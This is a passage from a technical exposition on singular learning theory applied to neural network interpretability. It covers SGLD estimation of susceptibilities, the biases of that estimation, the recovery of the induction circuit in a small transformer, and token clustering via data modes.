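The free-energy formula implies that the posterior concentrates on the program with the lowest LLC. If we leave out constant factors, after 10,000 examples the majority vote is about 1,000 times as probable as the program that needs all three entries, and the program that ignores two entries is about 10 times as probable as the majority vote. A program becomes more probable by having many nearby versions that still work, not by correcting errors as such, and ignoring an entry leaves even more of these versions than protecting it does.

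This is a good argument that the posterior can distinguish between mechanisms with the same outputs, but it is weaker support for inferring mechanisms from a trained neural network. The geometry depends on the choice of universal machine, the way errors enter and the number of steps the program runs. Murfet and Troiani also note that there is no general formal definition of a program's "internal structure" to compare with the geometry, so their evidence consists of examples. They expect smaller terms in the free energy may matter too.

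Inferring structure from geometry is harder than inferring geometry from structure, because different mechanisms can have the same LLC. For example, a program that uses only the first entry and one that uses only the second both have an LLC of 1/2. Treating each entry as a separate component would distinguish them, since extra data that depend on this part of the code would constrain the first entry in one program and the second in the other. A response matrix could show that difference if the researcher has divided the code in the right places. Elliott and Murfet describe a later theorem about noisy Turing machines that makes this precise for programs with separate subroutines.

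## Estimating susceptibilities by sampling weights

We can work out a response matrix by hand when a model has only one or two weights. For a real network, researchers estimate it from a sample of nearby weights, usually drawn with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). This method, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed in 2011, uses random noise to keep the weights moving around a minimum instead of settling into it.

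### The procedure

To estimate how one component responds to individual tokens, Baker and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Start at the trained weights w* and hold every weight outside the component fixed.
2. Move the component's weights v by one SGLD step:
 v ← v − (ε/2) [t ∇L_m(v) + γ(v − v*)] + η.
 Here ε is the step size, L_m is the loss on a random batch of m examples, and η is fresh Gaussian noise with variance ε in each weight. The term with γ pulls v back towards its trained value v*.
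3. Record the excess loss, L_n(w) − L_n(w*), and the loss ℓ_xy(w) on each token of interest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 recorded settings. The resulting sequence of weights is a chain, and each recorded setting is a draw.
5. Run a second chain from w* in which all the network's weights move, and record the token losses and the average loss.
6. For each token, compute
 χ̂_xy = −A[(L_n − L_n(w*)) (ℓ_xy − L_n)] + A[L_n − L_n(w*)] × B[ℓ_xy − L_n],
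 where A averages over the component's chain and B over the full chain.
7. Repeat with new random noise and average the estimates over the chains.
8. Do the same for every other component, then standardize each column of the response matrix.

Suppose three draws for a head have excess losses of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the token's loss exceeds the average loss by 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The covariance is 0.00067, so fluctuations within the head's chain contribute −0.00067 to the estimate. If the token's loss exceeds the average loss by a mean of 1.15 in the full chain, compared with 1.10 in the head's chain, the difference adds 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, and the estimate becomes +0.00033.

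A small error in the full chain's average can therefore change an estimate's sign. Every component's estimate uses this average, multiplied by that component's mean excess loss, so an error in it adds the same pattern across tokens to every column. Standardizing the columns does not remove this pattern. Subtracting each row's mean, as Gordon and colleagues do, removes it completely only if it is equally strong in every standardized column.

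### What the settings do

For their 3-million-parameter transformer, Baker and colleagues took over the settings that Wang and colleagues had used to estimate learning coefficients, with fewer draws and smaller batches for single tokens:

| Setting | Text collections | Single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Strength of the loss, t | 30 | 30 |
| Strength of the pull, γ | 300 | 300 |
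| Batch size m | 64 | 16 |
| Draws per chain | 200 | 100 |
| Chains | 4 | 4 |

The balance between t and γ determines how much the sample reflects the loss. The localized posterior has variance 1/(tk + γ) in a direction of curvature k, so the loss matters more than the pull here only if k is above 10. In directions with lower curvature, the pull largely determines the spread, and the standard deviation is at most 0.058. The update rule depends on n and β only through their product t = nβ.

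The step size affects accuracy. If we write κ for tk + γ, the long-run variance of an SGLD chain in a quadratic valley is

1/(κ(1 − εκ/4)),

which is always larger than the correct value, 1/κ. At ε = 0.001 the excess is 8% in a flat direction and 82% where the curvature is 50. Above a curvature of about 123, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last and the chain diverges.

A smaller step reduces this bias but makes successive draws more alike. In a flat direction, each draw keeps 85% of the previous draw's displacement from w*. If every step counts as a draw, 200 draws estimate the average displacement about as precisely as 16 independent ones. With a step ten times smaller, 200 draws would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

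Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and this noise adds to the noise that the sampler injects deliberately. If the gradient for one weight has standard deviation s across examples, a batch of m examples adds variance (εt/2)²s²/m per step. This equals the variance of the injected noise when s is about 17 for batches of 64, or about 8 for batches of 16.

Running four independent chains halves the random error of a single chain, but it does not remove any bias the chains share. Baker and colleagues say sampling quality is their method's main limitation. They write that the effect of SGLD's settings on susceptibilities "remains poorly understood", and that averaging over chains only partly solves the problem of correlated draws.

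These estimates approximate the susceptibility as defined, because they use a finite dataset instead of the true distribution, a chain restricted to one component instead of sampling from the full posterior, and noisy draws instead of exact averages.

### From the true distribution to a finite dataset

*Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that the first approximation is consistent. If t = nβ grows without limit while β shrinks to zero, as with Watanabe's choice β = 1/log n, then the difference between the covariance computed from n examples and the one computed from the true distribution tends to zero in probability. This means that the probability of a difference above any fixed size tends to zero. Under a further condition, the average difference over possible datasets also tends to zero. The theorem covers singular models and the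 component observable.

We can see why β has to shrink by looking at a regular model. The minimum of L_n typically lies about 1/√n from the minimum of L, and the posterior's width is about 1/√(nβ), so the distance between the minima is roughly √β times the width. At β = 1, the distance and the width are comparable however much data we collect. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, the distance is about a quarter of the width.

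The theorem assumes independent examples, weights in a bounded region and a log-likelihood that is analytic in the weights. The last condition excludes networks with ReLU activations, which have kinks, but not the attention-only transformer that Baker and colleagues studied. Tokens within a document are not independent, but one can treat each whole context as a single example.

The result is limited because it concerns only the absolute difference. For the component observable, both covariances tend to zero as t grows, since the posterior concentrates where the excess loss is zero. An estimator that always returned zero would therefore also satisfy the theorem as stated. Showing that estimates have the right sign or relative size would require proving that the error shrinks faster than the susceptibility.

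In practice t is fixed, here at 30, which makes the first approximation easier to justify. If the weights stay in a bounded region, L_n converges uniformly to L as n grows, so the covariances also converge, usually to nonzero values.

The empirical covariance also has an exact meaning. Elliott and Murfet show that, for a token in the dataset and a fixed observable, β times the empirical susceptibility is the rate at which the observable's average under that dataset's posterior changes as the token gains weight and the rest of the dataset loses weight. This holds at any n, so the first approximation matters only for claims that go beyond the dataset.

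### From the full posterior to one component

A sampling chain that moves every weight would never land exactly on the slice where the weights outside the component keep their trained values, so researchers run a separate chain that moves only the component's weights. This gives the right averages on the slice but not the full posterior's density there.

With γ = 300, each outside weight in a flat direction multiplies this density by about 6.9, so a million such weights would multiply it by a number with about 840,000 digits.

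Standardizing each column removes the density, which is the same for every token in the column. Suppose a head's true susceptibilities to three tokens are 0.5, −1 and 0.5, and leaving out a density of 500 makes the estimates 0.001, −0.002 and 0.001. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both sets into 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71. Elliott and Murfet state their theorem for the covariance without the density, so the density does not affect the comparison.

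However, standardizing also removes real differences in how strongly components respond. A head that barely responds to any token gets the same spread of values as one that responds strongly. If most of the variation in a weak head's column is sampling error, standardizing enlarges that error too. The standardized matrix shows which tokens a head responds to most, but it can't show which head responds most to a given token in absolute terms.

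### From exact averages to noisy samples

Neither argument covers the third approximation, and Elliott and Murfet explicitly leave SGLD's bias out of their theorem. Existing guarantees for SGLD generally assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) show in *From Global to Local* that common versions of this assumption fail even for deep linear networks. With N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows faster than linearly. Earlier work proved that the full-batch version of the algorithm diverges in such cases.

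Sampling can go wrong in the two-weight network f(x) = abx, with w* at the origin and the settings in the table. If a and b are both larger than about 11, the gradient step moves them to the other side of the origin and even further out. But the localized posterior's standard deviation is only about 0.058, so a chain is extremely unlikely to get that far. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore propose testing whether a sampler correctly explores the neighbourhood of one minimum, rather than whether it can cover the whole posterior.

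Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark uses deep linear networks at weights whose exact local learning coefficient can be calculated. This improves on the earlier test by Lau and colleagues, where the exact values were only lower bounds for the coefficients at the chosen weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested the most degenerate weights in networks with up to about 100 million parameters, and more typical optimal weights in networks with up to about 10,000. They compared five samplers, including plain SGLD and RMSProp-SGLD, which takes smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large.

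Every sampler seemed to have a step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a significant share of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSProp-SGLD and a similar method based on the Adam optimizer were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Their estimates also varied less and ranked the coefficients correctly more often.

When the step was too large, RMSProp-SGLD gave estimates far above the theoretical maximum of d/2, while the Adam-like method got worse gradually. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-SGLD's obvious failure because real networks have no exact answer to check against. No sampler was best everywhere. Plain SGLD underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate weights but was accurate at the typical ones, where the two adaptive methods overestimated it.

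The study then measured attention heads in a four-layer transformer trained on ordinary text. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves over training, while plain SGLD did not. Plain SGLD could also return plausible but inaccurate values, with no obvious warning, when the step size was too large. The correct values for these heads are unknown, so this part tests stability more than accuracy.

This matters for the first susceptibility results because Baker and colleagues used plain SGLD. They checked that per-token estimates average to the estimate for a whole text collection, but this does not settle the question because both kinds of estimate came from nearly the same sampler settings and could share a bias.

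The benchmark is also easier than the real task in two ways. First, in a deep linear network, the coefficient is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the best weights, so a minimum like that of w⁴, with a coefficient of ¼, never occurs. Second, the coefficient depends on the average of a single loss, while a susceptibility depends on the covariance of two losses, which a sampler could estimate poorly even if it gets the average right. The benchmark gives good reason to prefer RMSProp-SGLD, but it doesn't measure how accurate any particular susceptibility is.

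### Training does not sample a posterior

A more basic objection, even with a perfect sampler, is that networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, which does not draw weights from a Bayesian posterior. SGD's noise comes from the choice of batches, so its size varies with the direction in weight space and the learning rate. The final weights also depend on where training started and on the order of the data, which a posterior average does not take into account.

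w* is usually only approximately a minimum of either L or L_n. Elliott and Murfet acknowledge this and note that the same is true of most applications of singular learning theory to neural networks.

Even a small slope in L at w* can affect a susceptibility. Suppose that in one direction L has slope 0.01 and curvature 2 at w*, while a token's loss has slope 1 and curvature 2. With t = 30 and γ = 300, the slopes contribute about 0.000023 to the covariance of the two losses, and the curvatures about 0.000015. At an exact minimum of L, the slopes would contribute nothing. In a network that has not finished training, a susceptibility may therefore partly reflect whether learning the token better would still lower the overall loss, and not only the shape of a minimum.

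Baker and colleagues reply that they want to study one particular trained network, not the collection of networks that a Bayesian learner would consider. The localized posterior is then a probe, a standard way to perturb the weights around w* and record how the losses vary together. SGD need not have sampled from this distribution, just as a magnet need not have formed in the field a physicist applies to it. The covariance identity also holds even if w* is not a minimum.

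This is a good reply for claims about the network as it stands, but some conclusions need more:

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Two heads respond differently to a token when weights near w* vary | Accurate sampling around w* |
| The difference would also appear with a new dataset from the same source | The above, and enough data for L_n to be close to L |
| The difference reflects the geometry of a singular minimum | The above, w* close to a minimum, and t large enough for the loss to outweigh the pull |
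| More training on such tokens would change the heads as predicted | Accurate sampling, and evidence that SGD responds as the posterior does |

The last row is the one that matters for choosing training data. To establish it, researchers have to change the data and train the network again, because no property of the posterior is sufficient.

### Computing costs

Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost for one saved version of a network grows as

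mC(T + kF),

where m is now the number of components, C is the number of draws (of the order of 100), T is the time for a training step, k is the number of text collections and F is the time to compute the losses on a batch. Each draw needs one training-style step and then a pass through the network for each collection.

For the small transformer, computing susceptibilities to whole text collections at 29 stages of training took ten A100 GPUs about 20 hours each. Computing per-token susceptibilities for four separately trained copies of the network at the end of training took 16 GPUs about 50 hours each, or 800 GPU-hours in total.

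They also ran the method on all 384 attention heads in each of two larger Pythia models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, at one stage of each model's training. This cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, or roughly $5 and $13 per head.

The main obstacle to scaling is that each component needs its own chains. Draws for one head can't be reused for another, because they hold the second head's weights fixed. The Bayesian influence function, by contrast, can be estimated for all pairs of tokens from one set of chains that vary all the network's weights. If a larger model has twice as many heads and each step takes three times as much compute, estimating the susceptibilities takes about six times as much compute.

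Baker and colleagues suggest that a subset of the heads may be enough, and they see no theoretical or practical obstacle to reaching 10 billion parameters. Their figures support this in terms of compute, but the samples may not stay close to w* at that size. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* found that a standard sampler had left the intended neighbourhood for every component.

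## The induction circuit in a 3-million-parameter transformer

Baker and colleagues first tried the response matrix on a small language model in which researchers had already sorted the attention heads by function. If the matrix reflects internal structure, heads that work together should stand out in it. The induction circuit, the group of heads that continues repeated sequences, was the obvious structure to look for.

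### The model and its known heads

The model is a two-layer transformer with 16 attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. Wang and colleagues had tracked the same heads through training in their 2024 study of refined learning coefficients. A head's name gives its layer and its position, both counted from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer. The training text came from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other documents.

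In the same study, Wang and colleagues identified previous-token and current-token heads by their attention patterns, and induction heads by a standard test from earlier work. They called the remaining heads, which are outside the induction circuit, multigram heads because ablating one of them mostly harmed the prediction of common token sequences. Ablation also linked three of these heads, 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, to closing brackets.

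Researchers trained four copies of the model from different starting weights and with the data in a different order. The circuit formed in different heads each time:

| Training run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

A method that always picked out the same positions would therefore fail on most of the copies.

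### Principal component analysis

Baker and colleagues drew 20,000 random tokens from each of their text collections, which included code, patents, legal opinions and e-mails. They built a standardized response matrix for each layer and applied principal component analysis (PCA).

PCA treats each token as a point in a space with one dimension per head. The first component is the direction in which the points spread out most, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. A component's loadings are the weights it gives to the heads, and a token's score is its position along the component. If there were only two heads, and their standardized susceptibilities had a correlation of 0.99, the first component would weight both heads equally and account for 99.5% of the variance. The second would be the difference between the heads, so any specialization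 would show up in the remaining 0.5%. A component's overall sign is arbitrary, so only the contrast between positive and negative loadings is meaningful.

To interpret the components, the researchers looked at the tokens with the most extreme scores and counted how many followed each of six patterns:

- word starts, which are a space followed by letters;
- word parts;
- word ends;
- induction patterns;
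- spacing, such as spaces and line breaks;
- right delimiters, such as closing brackets.

They chose these patterns themselves, but PCA does not use them. The results were:

| Component | Variance in layer 0 | Variance in layer 1 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word boundaries |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Bracket matching, less clearly |

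### The component that all heads share

The first component weights all the heads in a layer about equally. It accounts for so much of the variance that the average correlation between two heads must be about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1, so the heads respond almost identically on most tokens. Their susceptibilities are mostly positive for word ends, induction patterns and right delimiters, and mostly negative for word starts and spaces. The tokenizer splits "wavelength" into "wa", "vel" and "ength", and the word end "ength" is among the most positive tokens for several heads.

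Baker and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to divide tokens into words, one of the first problems infants face in learning a language. This describes the tokens reasonably well, but it is less clear that the component reflects something each head does. On the usual reading of the signs, nearly every head would be suppressing the correct ending of "wavelength".

Another possible explanation is a term in every head's estimate that comes from the chain in which all the network's weights move. If moving all the weights raises the average loss by 1 but the loss on "ength" by 3, this term adds roughly twice a head's mean excess loss to that head's estimate, whatever the head's function.

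This would account for which tokens are positive. Context makes word ends, repeated pairs and closing brackets easy to predict, so the loss on them can rise a lot when the network's weights are disturbed. Word starts are hard to predict even for an intact network. However, for head 0:0 the researchers found very little correlation between a token's susceptibility and its loss at the trained weights, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But a space can have a low loss just because spaces are common, and a damaged network may still predict it well. Computing the two parts of the estimate separately would show how much of the first component comes from the shared term.

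### The component that contains the circuit

The second component separates the heads in each layer into two groups. In the first training run, its loadings are positive on heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 in layer 0 and 1:6 and 1:7 in layer 1, and negative on all the others. The five heads with positive loadings are exactly those that the earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit. The tokens at the component's extremes are mainly induction patterns at one end and word ends at the other.

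This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The first component weights all eight heads about equally, so the second must have positive loadings on some heads and negative loadings on others. There are 127 ways to split eight heads into two groups, so if every split were equally likely, the one that separates the circuit's heads from the rest would have a 1 in 127 chance of appearing in a given layer. Baker and colleagues report that the circuit's heads also had the positive loadings in the other three training runs, where different heads form the circuit.

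What counts as a match depends slightly on how the induction circuit is defined. The textbook circuit contains previous-token heads and induction heads, but no current-token head. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) explicitly defines the circuit to include the current-token head. If we accept a split that matches either definition, the odds in layer 0 become 2 in 127, which is still small.

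The second component shows a contrast between the circuit and the other heads. Baker and colleagues interpret it to mean that the circuit expresses induction patterns while the other heads suppress them, and that the roles are reversed for word ends. This interpretation goes further than the data support, because the first component already makes most heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns positive, so a head in the circuit can stand out just by being less positive than the rest. In the patent texts, the layer-1 multigram heads had higher susceptibilities on induction patterns than on tokens in general, and so, to a lesser extent, did the induction head 1:6.

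The analysis also treated the two layers separately, so joining the layer-0 and layer-1 heads into one circuit requires noticing that the second component of each layer involves the same kinds of tokens. *Embryology of a Language Model* instead analysed all 16 heads together. The first component of the combined matrix explained 95.19% of the variance and the second explained 2.62%. The second component's loadings were broadly positive in layer 0 and negative in layer 1. They were strongest in layer 0 on the previous-token and current-token heads, and least negative in layer 1 on the induction heads. The other three runs showed the same pattern.

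The circuit therefore influences this component, but the main contrast is between the layers. Someone who did not already know about the circuit and ran only the combined analysis could easily have missed it.

As a further check, Baker and colleagues applied PCA to susceptibilities to whole text collections, measured at 29 points in training. The first three components accounted for 85.78%, 10.76% and 1.63% of the variance. The second contrasted the layer-1 multigram heads with head 0:1. The third had strong negative loadings on both induction heads and a strong positive loading on the current-token head, 0:5. The analysis confirms that induction heads and multigram heads respond differently, but it does not group the whole induction circuit together.

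### Is two per cent of the variance too little?

The circuit appears in the second component, which accounts for less than 2% of the variance in layer 0 and less than 0.4% in layer 1. The much larger first component reflects what the heads have in common, so differences between heads can only appear in the remaining variance. The second component accounts for 39% of that remainder in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1, so its small share of the total does not by itself mean that it is noise.

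Baker and colleagues tested its stability by making ten draws of 20,000 tokens from each collection. The loadings and the shares of each pattern changed little from draw to draw. The result therefore doesn't depend on which tokens they chose, but it could still reflect an error in the sampled weights, since only the tokens varied. The four training runs are better evidence on that point because each needed its own sampling chains.

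The third component is harder to distinguish from noise. In layer 1 it accounts for 0.11% of the variance, compared with an average of 0.08% for the last six components. But it has some connection with brackets. Right delimiters are common at its negative extreme in both layers, and the five heads with positive loadings include 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, the three heads that ablation had linked to bracket matching.

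Another of the five, 1:4, has a less obvious role. Earlier work found that it helps with verb-particle phrases, such as "pick" followed later by "up", and with the slashes in web addresses. Baker and colleagues suggest that some of these patterns could count as brackets in a broad sense. That is possible, but so broad a definition would fit many heads, and they call the match less clear than the one for induction.

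### Comparison with loss and ablation

The correlation between susceptibilities and ablation effects was negligible for heads 0:0 and 1:2 on computer code and mathematics problems. In a passage of legal text, the repeated token pairs are visible in the positive susceptibilities for head 1:4, but not in the ablation results or the original losses.

We can't infer much about the second component from the lack of correlation, though it seems to conflict with that component's success in separating heads that earlier researchers had labelled partly by ablation. The second component accounts for only 0.39% of the variance. Even if the effect of ablating a typical layer-1 head matched that component perfectly and had no relation to the others, its correlation with the head's raw susceptibility would be only about 0.06. A more informative comparison would first remove the response that all the heads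 share. If ablation effects were still unrelated to what remained, the method would have a more serious problem.

Ablation is not a perfect standard either. Later layers sometimes compensate for a missing head (self-repair), which hides part of what the head normally does. Ablation also puts the network in a state it never encountered in training. Some disagreement between the two methods is therefore expected, and where they disagree, either could be wrong about a particular head.

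The sign of a susceptibility can depend on the context, as it did for head 0:0 and the word "to". On the technology forum Hacker News, head 1:7 has positive susceptibilities to the slash in web addresses and negative ones to the slash in phrases like "saving/committing". Average susceptibilities also rise with the length of the context. The rise is steepest in the six layer-1 multigram heads, starting at about the tenth token. This may be because longer contexts contain more repeated pairs, for which these heads have especially high susceptibilities, but Baker and colleagues say they do not have a full explanation.

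Sometimes a head's susceptibilities for single tokens explain its unusual susceptibility to a whole dataset. Head 0:1 has a much more negative susceptibility to GitHub code than the other heads do. In a sample of 163,000 tokens, its negative values added up to about 60,000 more in magnitude than those of head 0:0. Spaces, which are common in code, accounted for about 17,000 of this difference. Their average susceptibility was −1.89 for 0:1 and −1.49 for 0:0.

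A head's overall susceptibility can also be close to zero even when the head responds strongly to many individual tokens. For web pages, which make up about 18% of the Pile, the positive per-token values for head 0:0 added up to about 128,000 and the negative values to about −130,000. These almost cancel because web pages as a whole resemble the training text.

### How the pattern forms during training

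A circuit that forms during training should appear in the response matrix at about the same time. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues checked this by computing the susceptibilities of 260,000 tokens across all 16 heads at four stages of training. They plotted the results with UMAP, which maps high-dimensional points to two or three dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together.

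The points, coloured by token pattern, form a long, thin shape that the paper calls a "rainbow serpent". The first principal component runs along its length and the second across its width. At step 900 the first component accounts for 98.81% of the variance, and the patterns are mostly mixed together. They are still mixed across the width at step 9,000. By step 17,500 the shape has thickened, with induction patterns along one side and word ends along the other.

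The change also appears in the original susceptibilities, so it is not an artifact of UMAP. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens grew from 2.3% to 6.4%.

The timing agrees with older measures of the circuit. The induction heads got better at attending to the right earlier token, and the network got better at using earlier context, mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,500. A measure of how strongly the induction heads read the output of the previous-token heads began to rise around step 2,000 and changed pace at about step 8,500. The average susceptibility to induction patterns also began to rise slowly around step 2,000, then sped up some time before step 10,000.

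The agreement is good evidence that the response matrix tracks a real change in the network. It also adds to the doubts about the words "expression" and "suppression". The average susceptibility to induction patterns became more positive in both layers while the network was learning to predict them. Reading positive values as suppression would mean that the network suppressed these patterns more as it got better at predicting them. The result fits the other explanation, that disturbing the weights raises the loss more on tokens the network predicts well.

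### A structure for runs of spaces

Finding a known circuit shows that a method can work, but not that it can find something new. The clearest new finding in *Embryology of a Language Model* is a cluster of spacing tokens that separates from the main body of points at step 9,000. The cluster later rejoins the body and sticks out from it, so the paper calls it the "spacing fin".

The tokens in the fin are mostly spaces that follow other spaces, as in indented code. Tokens further out tend to follow longer runs of spaces, and the longest run in the sample had 665 spacing tokens. Wang and colleagues infer that the network has learned to distinguish spacing tokens from one another and count them, perhaps using many heads at once, but they have no explanation of how it does this.

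The susceptibilities seem to vary with the length of a run of spaces, since averages for individual heads change with the number of preceding spaces. This doesn't show that the network counts the spaces, because an attention head averages information over earlier tokens, and its output could change gradually as spaces fill more of the context. One could test for counting by checking whether the network's predictions depend on the exact length of a run, and then disabling the heads that seem to be involved.

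The fin is visible in the UMAP pictures but not in the first three principal components. Wang and colleagues suggest that the information is in the fourth or later components, none of which accounts for more than 0.33% of the variance. UMAP can create false clusters and distort distances, so they redrew the pictures with a wide range of settings and relied only on features that appeared in all of them. The tokenizer probably matters too. Its small vocabulary turns much of the text into separate space tokens, which increases the benefit of learning about them.

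All four training runs ended with the same broad arrangement of patterns and a spacing fin. During training, the spacing tokens separated from the main body in runs 1 and 2, but not in runs 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues did not investigate why. They take the similar final shapes as a sign that the overall organization depends on the architecture and the data, while which head does which job depends on chance. Four runs of one small architecture on one collection of text show that the arrangement is repeatable in that setting, but not that it is universal.

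### How independent is the evidence?

George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet co-wrote both *Structural Inference* and the earlier study that labelled the heads, so they knew which heads to look for when they interpreted the components. The choice of token patterns raises a similar concern, since the induction pattern was included partly because of earlier research on induction heads. With a different list of patterns, the same component might have received another name.

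These objections apply more to the names than to the grouping of the heads. The heads were labeled before the susceptibilities were computed, and PCA used neither these labels nor the token patterns. The researchers could still choose how to divide the network, which components to discuss and how to describe them. The layer-by-layer and combined analyses differ, which shows that such choices matter. A blind test would be more convincing. One team could compute the response matrices for newly trained networks and use them to name the heads in each circuit, and another could identify the heads by attention patterns and ablation without seeing the first team's answers.

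The structure might not depend on the shape of the loss at all, in which case random changes to the weights would reveal it just as well. This is a reasonable worry because, with the researchers' settings, the pull towards the trained weights outweighs the loss in every direction of low curvature. Gordon and colleagues later ran this control on Pythia-14M by removing the loss from the sampling distribution, and the components' susceptibilities became harder to tell apart. The same control on the 3-million-parameter model would show whether its second component also depends on the loss.

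Baker and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that simple analysis finds simple patterns in a simple model. They do not expect PCA alone to be enough for larger networks that have learned more complicated patterns.

No other group appears to have published a replication. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, which comes from outside the group, describes the result without repeating the experiment. It also notes that the framework does not address whether a network would respond the same way each time if training continued. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* applies susceptibilities to another kind of network, but its observables are losses on whole datasets, so it does not test whether the method can identify a head's function. The closest things to a replication are therefore the four training runs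 and the attempt in *Patterning* to alter the circuit by changing the training data.

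## Clusters of tokens and patterns in the data

Principal components capture the broadest differences between tokens. There may also be finer groups of tokens whose rows in the response matrix are nearly the same. Gordon and colleagues looked for such groups in Pythia-14M and found 510. They call their method spectroscopy, after the technique of inferring a molecule's structure from the frequencies of light it absorbs. In this analogy, patterns in the training text, called modes, correspond to the molecule's natural frequencies.

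### Modes of a data distribution

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, define modes using singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns. Gordon and colleagues illustrate this with contexts that end in a full stop. Context C always leads to a capitalized word, N always leads to a newline, and E can lead to either. Suppose the three are equally common, with these probabilities for the next token:

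| | After C | After N | After E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalized word | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Newline | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Chen and Murfet first multiply each column by the square root of the context's probability, so that common contexts count for more. The decomposition then gives

q(y | x) = Σ_i s_i a_i(x) b_i(y).

Each term is one mode. The singular value s_i is the mode's overall size, a_i(x) is the strength of the pattern in context x, and b_i(y) is its strength in the next token y. The table has two modes:

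| Mode | s | a for C, N, E | b for capitalized word, newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.707, 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 1.225, −1.225, 0 | 0.707, −0.707 |

The first mode predicts an even split after every full stop, and the second adjusts that prediction to the context. For a capitalized word after C, the first mode contributes 0.707 × 1 × 0.707 = 0.5 and the second contributes 0.577 × 1.225 × 0.707 = 0.5, which add up to 1. After N, the second mode contributes −0.5, so the total is 0. After E, the second mode contributes nothing.

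Modes need not match the categories a linguist would choose. If E led to a capitalized word 90% of the time, the first mode would be almost entirely about capitalized words (b = 0.99, compared with 0.11 for newlines), and the second would be almost entirely about newlines.

Chen and Murfet call a simpler kind of mode a collective bigram. It is a set of contexts that are always followed by the same token y, where y never occurs anywhere else. Real text contains rough versions of collective bigrams. Chen and Murfet computed modes for short contexts in the Pile, without weighting the columns. One mode for two-token contexts consists mostly of the next token "to" after contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected". Another consists mostly of closing brackets after openings such as "(ii".

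### From modes to susceptibilities

The network's losses also form a table, with one entry ℓ_xy(w) for each context and next token. We can expand this table in the same patterns if we let the context pattern of one mode combine with the token pattern of another. To complete the set, we may also need patterns with a singular value of zero. The example needs one, a third context pattern equal to 0.707 for C and N and −1.414 for E. The expansion is

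ℓ_xy(w) = Σ_ij a_i(x) b_j(y) Φ_ij(w), where Φ_ij(w) = Σ_xy q(x) a_i(x) b_j(y) ℓ_xy(w).

Gordon and colleagues call the factor a_i(x) b_j(y) a propensity. It depends only on the data. Φ_ij depends on the weights, but it is the same for every token. The average of a_i(x) b_j(y) over the data is s_i if i = j and zero otherwise, so L = Σ_i s_i Φ_ii. Substituting both expansions into χ_xy = −Cov[φ, ℓ_xy − L] gives

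χ_xy = Σ_ij a_i(x) b_j(y) χ_ij − Σ_i s_i χ_ii, with χ_ij = −Cov[φ, Φ_ij].

A token's susceptibility is therefore a sum over pairs of patterns. Each term multiplies how strongly the token shows the pair by how strongly the component responds to that pair. The last sum is the same for all tokens.

Gordon and colleagues use this to explain clusters. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, they have similar propensities on the main modes, so their susceptibilities should be close.

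This argument also assumes that the network responds weakly to most of the patterns that distinguish the tokens' contexts, since tokens can cluster only if it does. Over the complete set of patterns, the squared distance between the propensities of two tokens in different contexts x and x′ is always 1/q(x) + 1/q(x′), however similar the reasons are. In the example, it is 6 for every such pair. For contexts of several hundred tokens, it is enormous because each such context is so rare.

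The response to a pattern can be weak because the network has not learned it. Suppose the network does not distinguish between C, N and E at w* or at any nearby weights. Each loss then depends only on the next token, so χ_ij is zero whenever it involves the second or third context pattern. A capitalized word therefore has the same susceptibility after C as after E. A capitalized word and a newline can still have different susceptibilities, because the network can distinguish these tokens without distinguishing their contexts.

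A network's response to a pattern is also zero if it has learned the pattern so robustly that nearby weights all handle it equally well, so a zero response doesn't reliably show that the network hasn't learned the pattern.

Chen and Murfet prove a related result for the LLC. If small modes barely affect the gradient of the loss, then sampling chains run with and without those modes stay close, so the LLC estimate hardly changes. This supports the idea that posterior sampling is insensitive to patterns a network cannot learn, but the theorem assumes that the effect on the gradient is weak and does not show that this holds in real networks. It also requires the pull towards w* to outweigh the curvature of the loss in every direction. With the settings that Gordon and colleagues used for Pythia-14M, t = 3 and γ = 300, the theorem would apply only if no curvature exceeded 100.

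Gordon and colleagues further suggest that a cluster forms when its tokens share one dominant mode, which means that the terms with i = j matter most. Their own example does not fit this:

| Propensity | Capitalized word after C | Newline after N |
|---|---|---|
| a₁b₁ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
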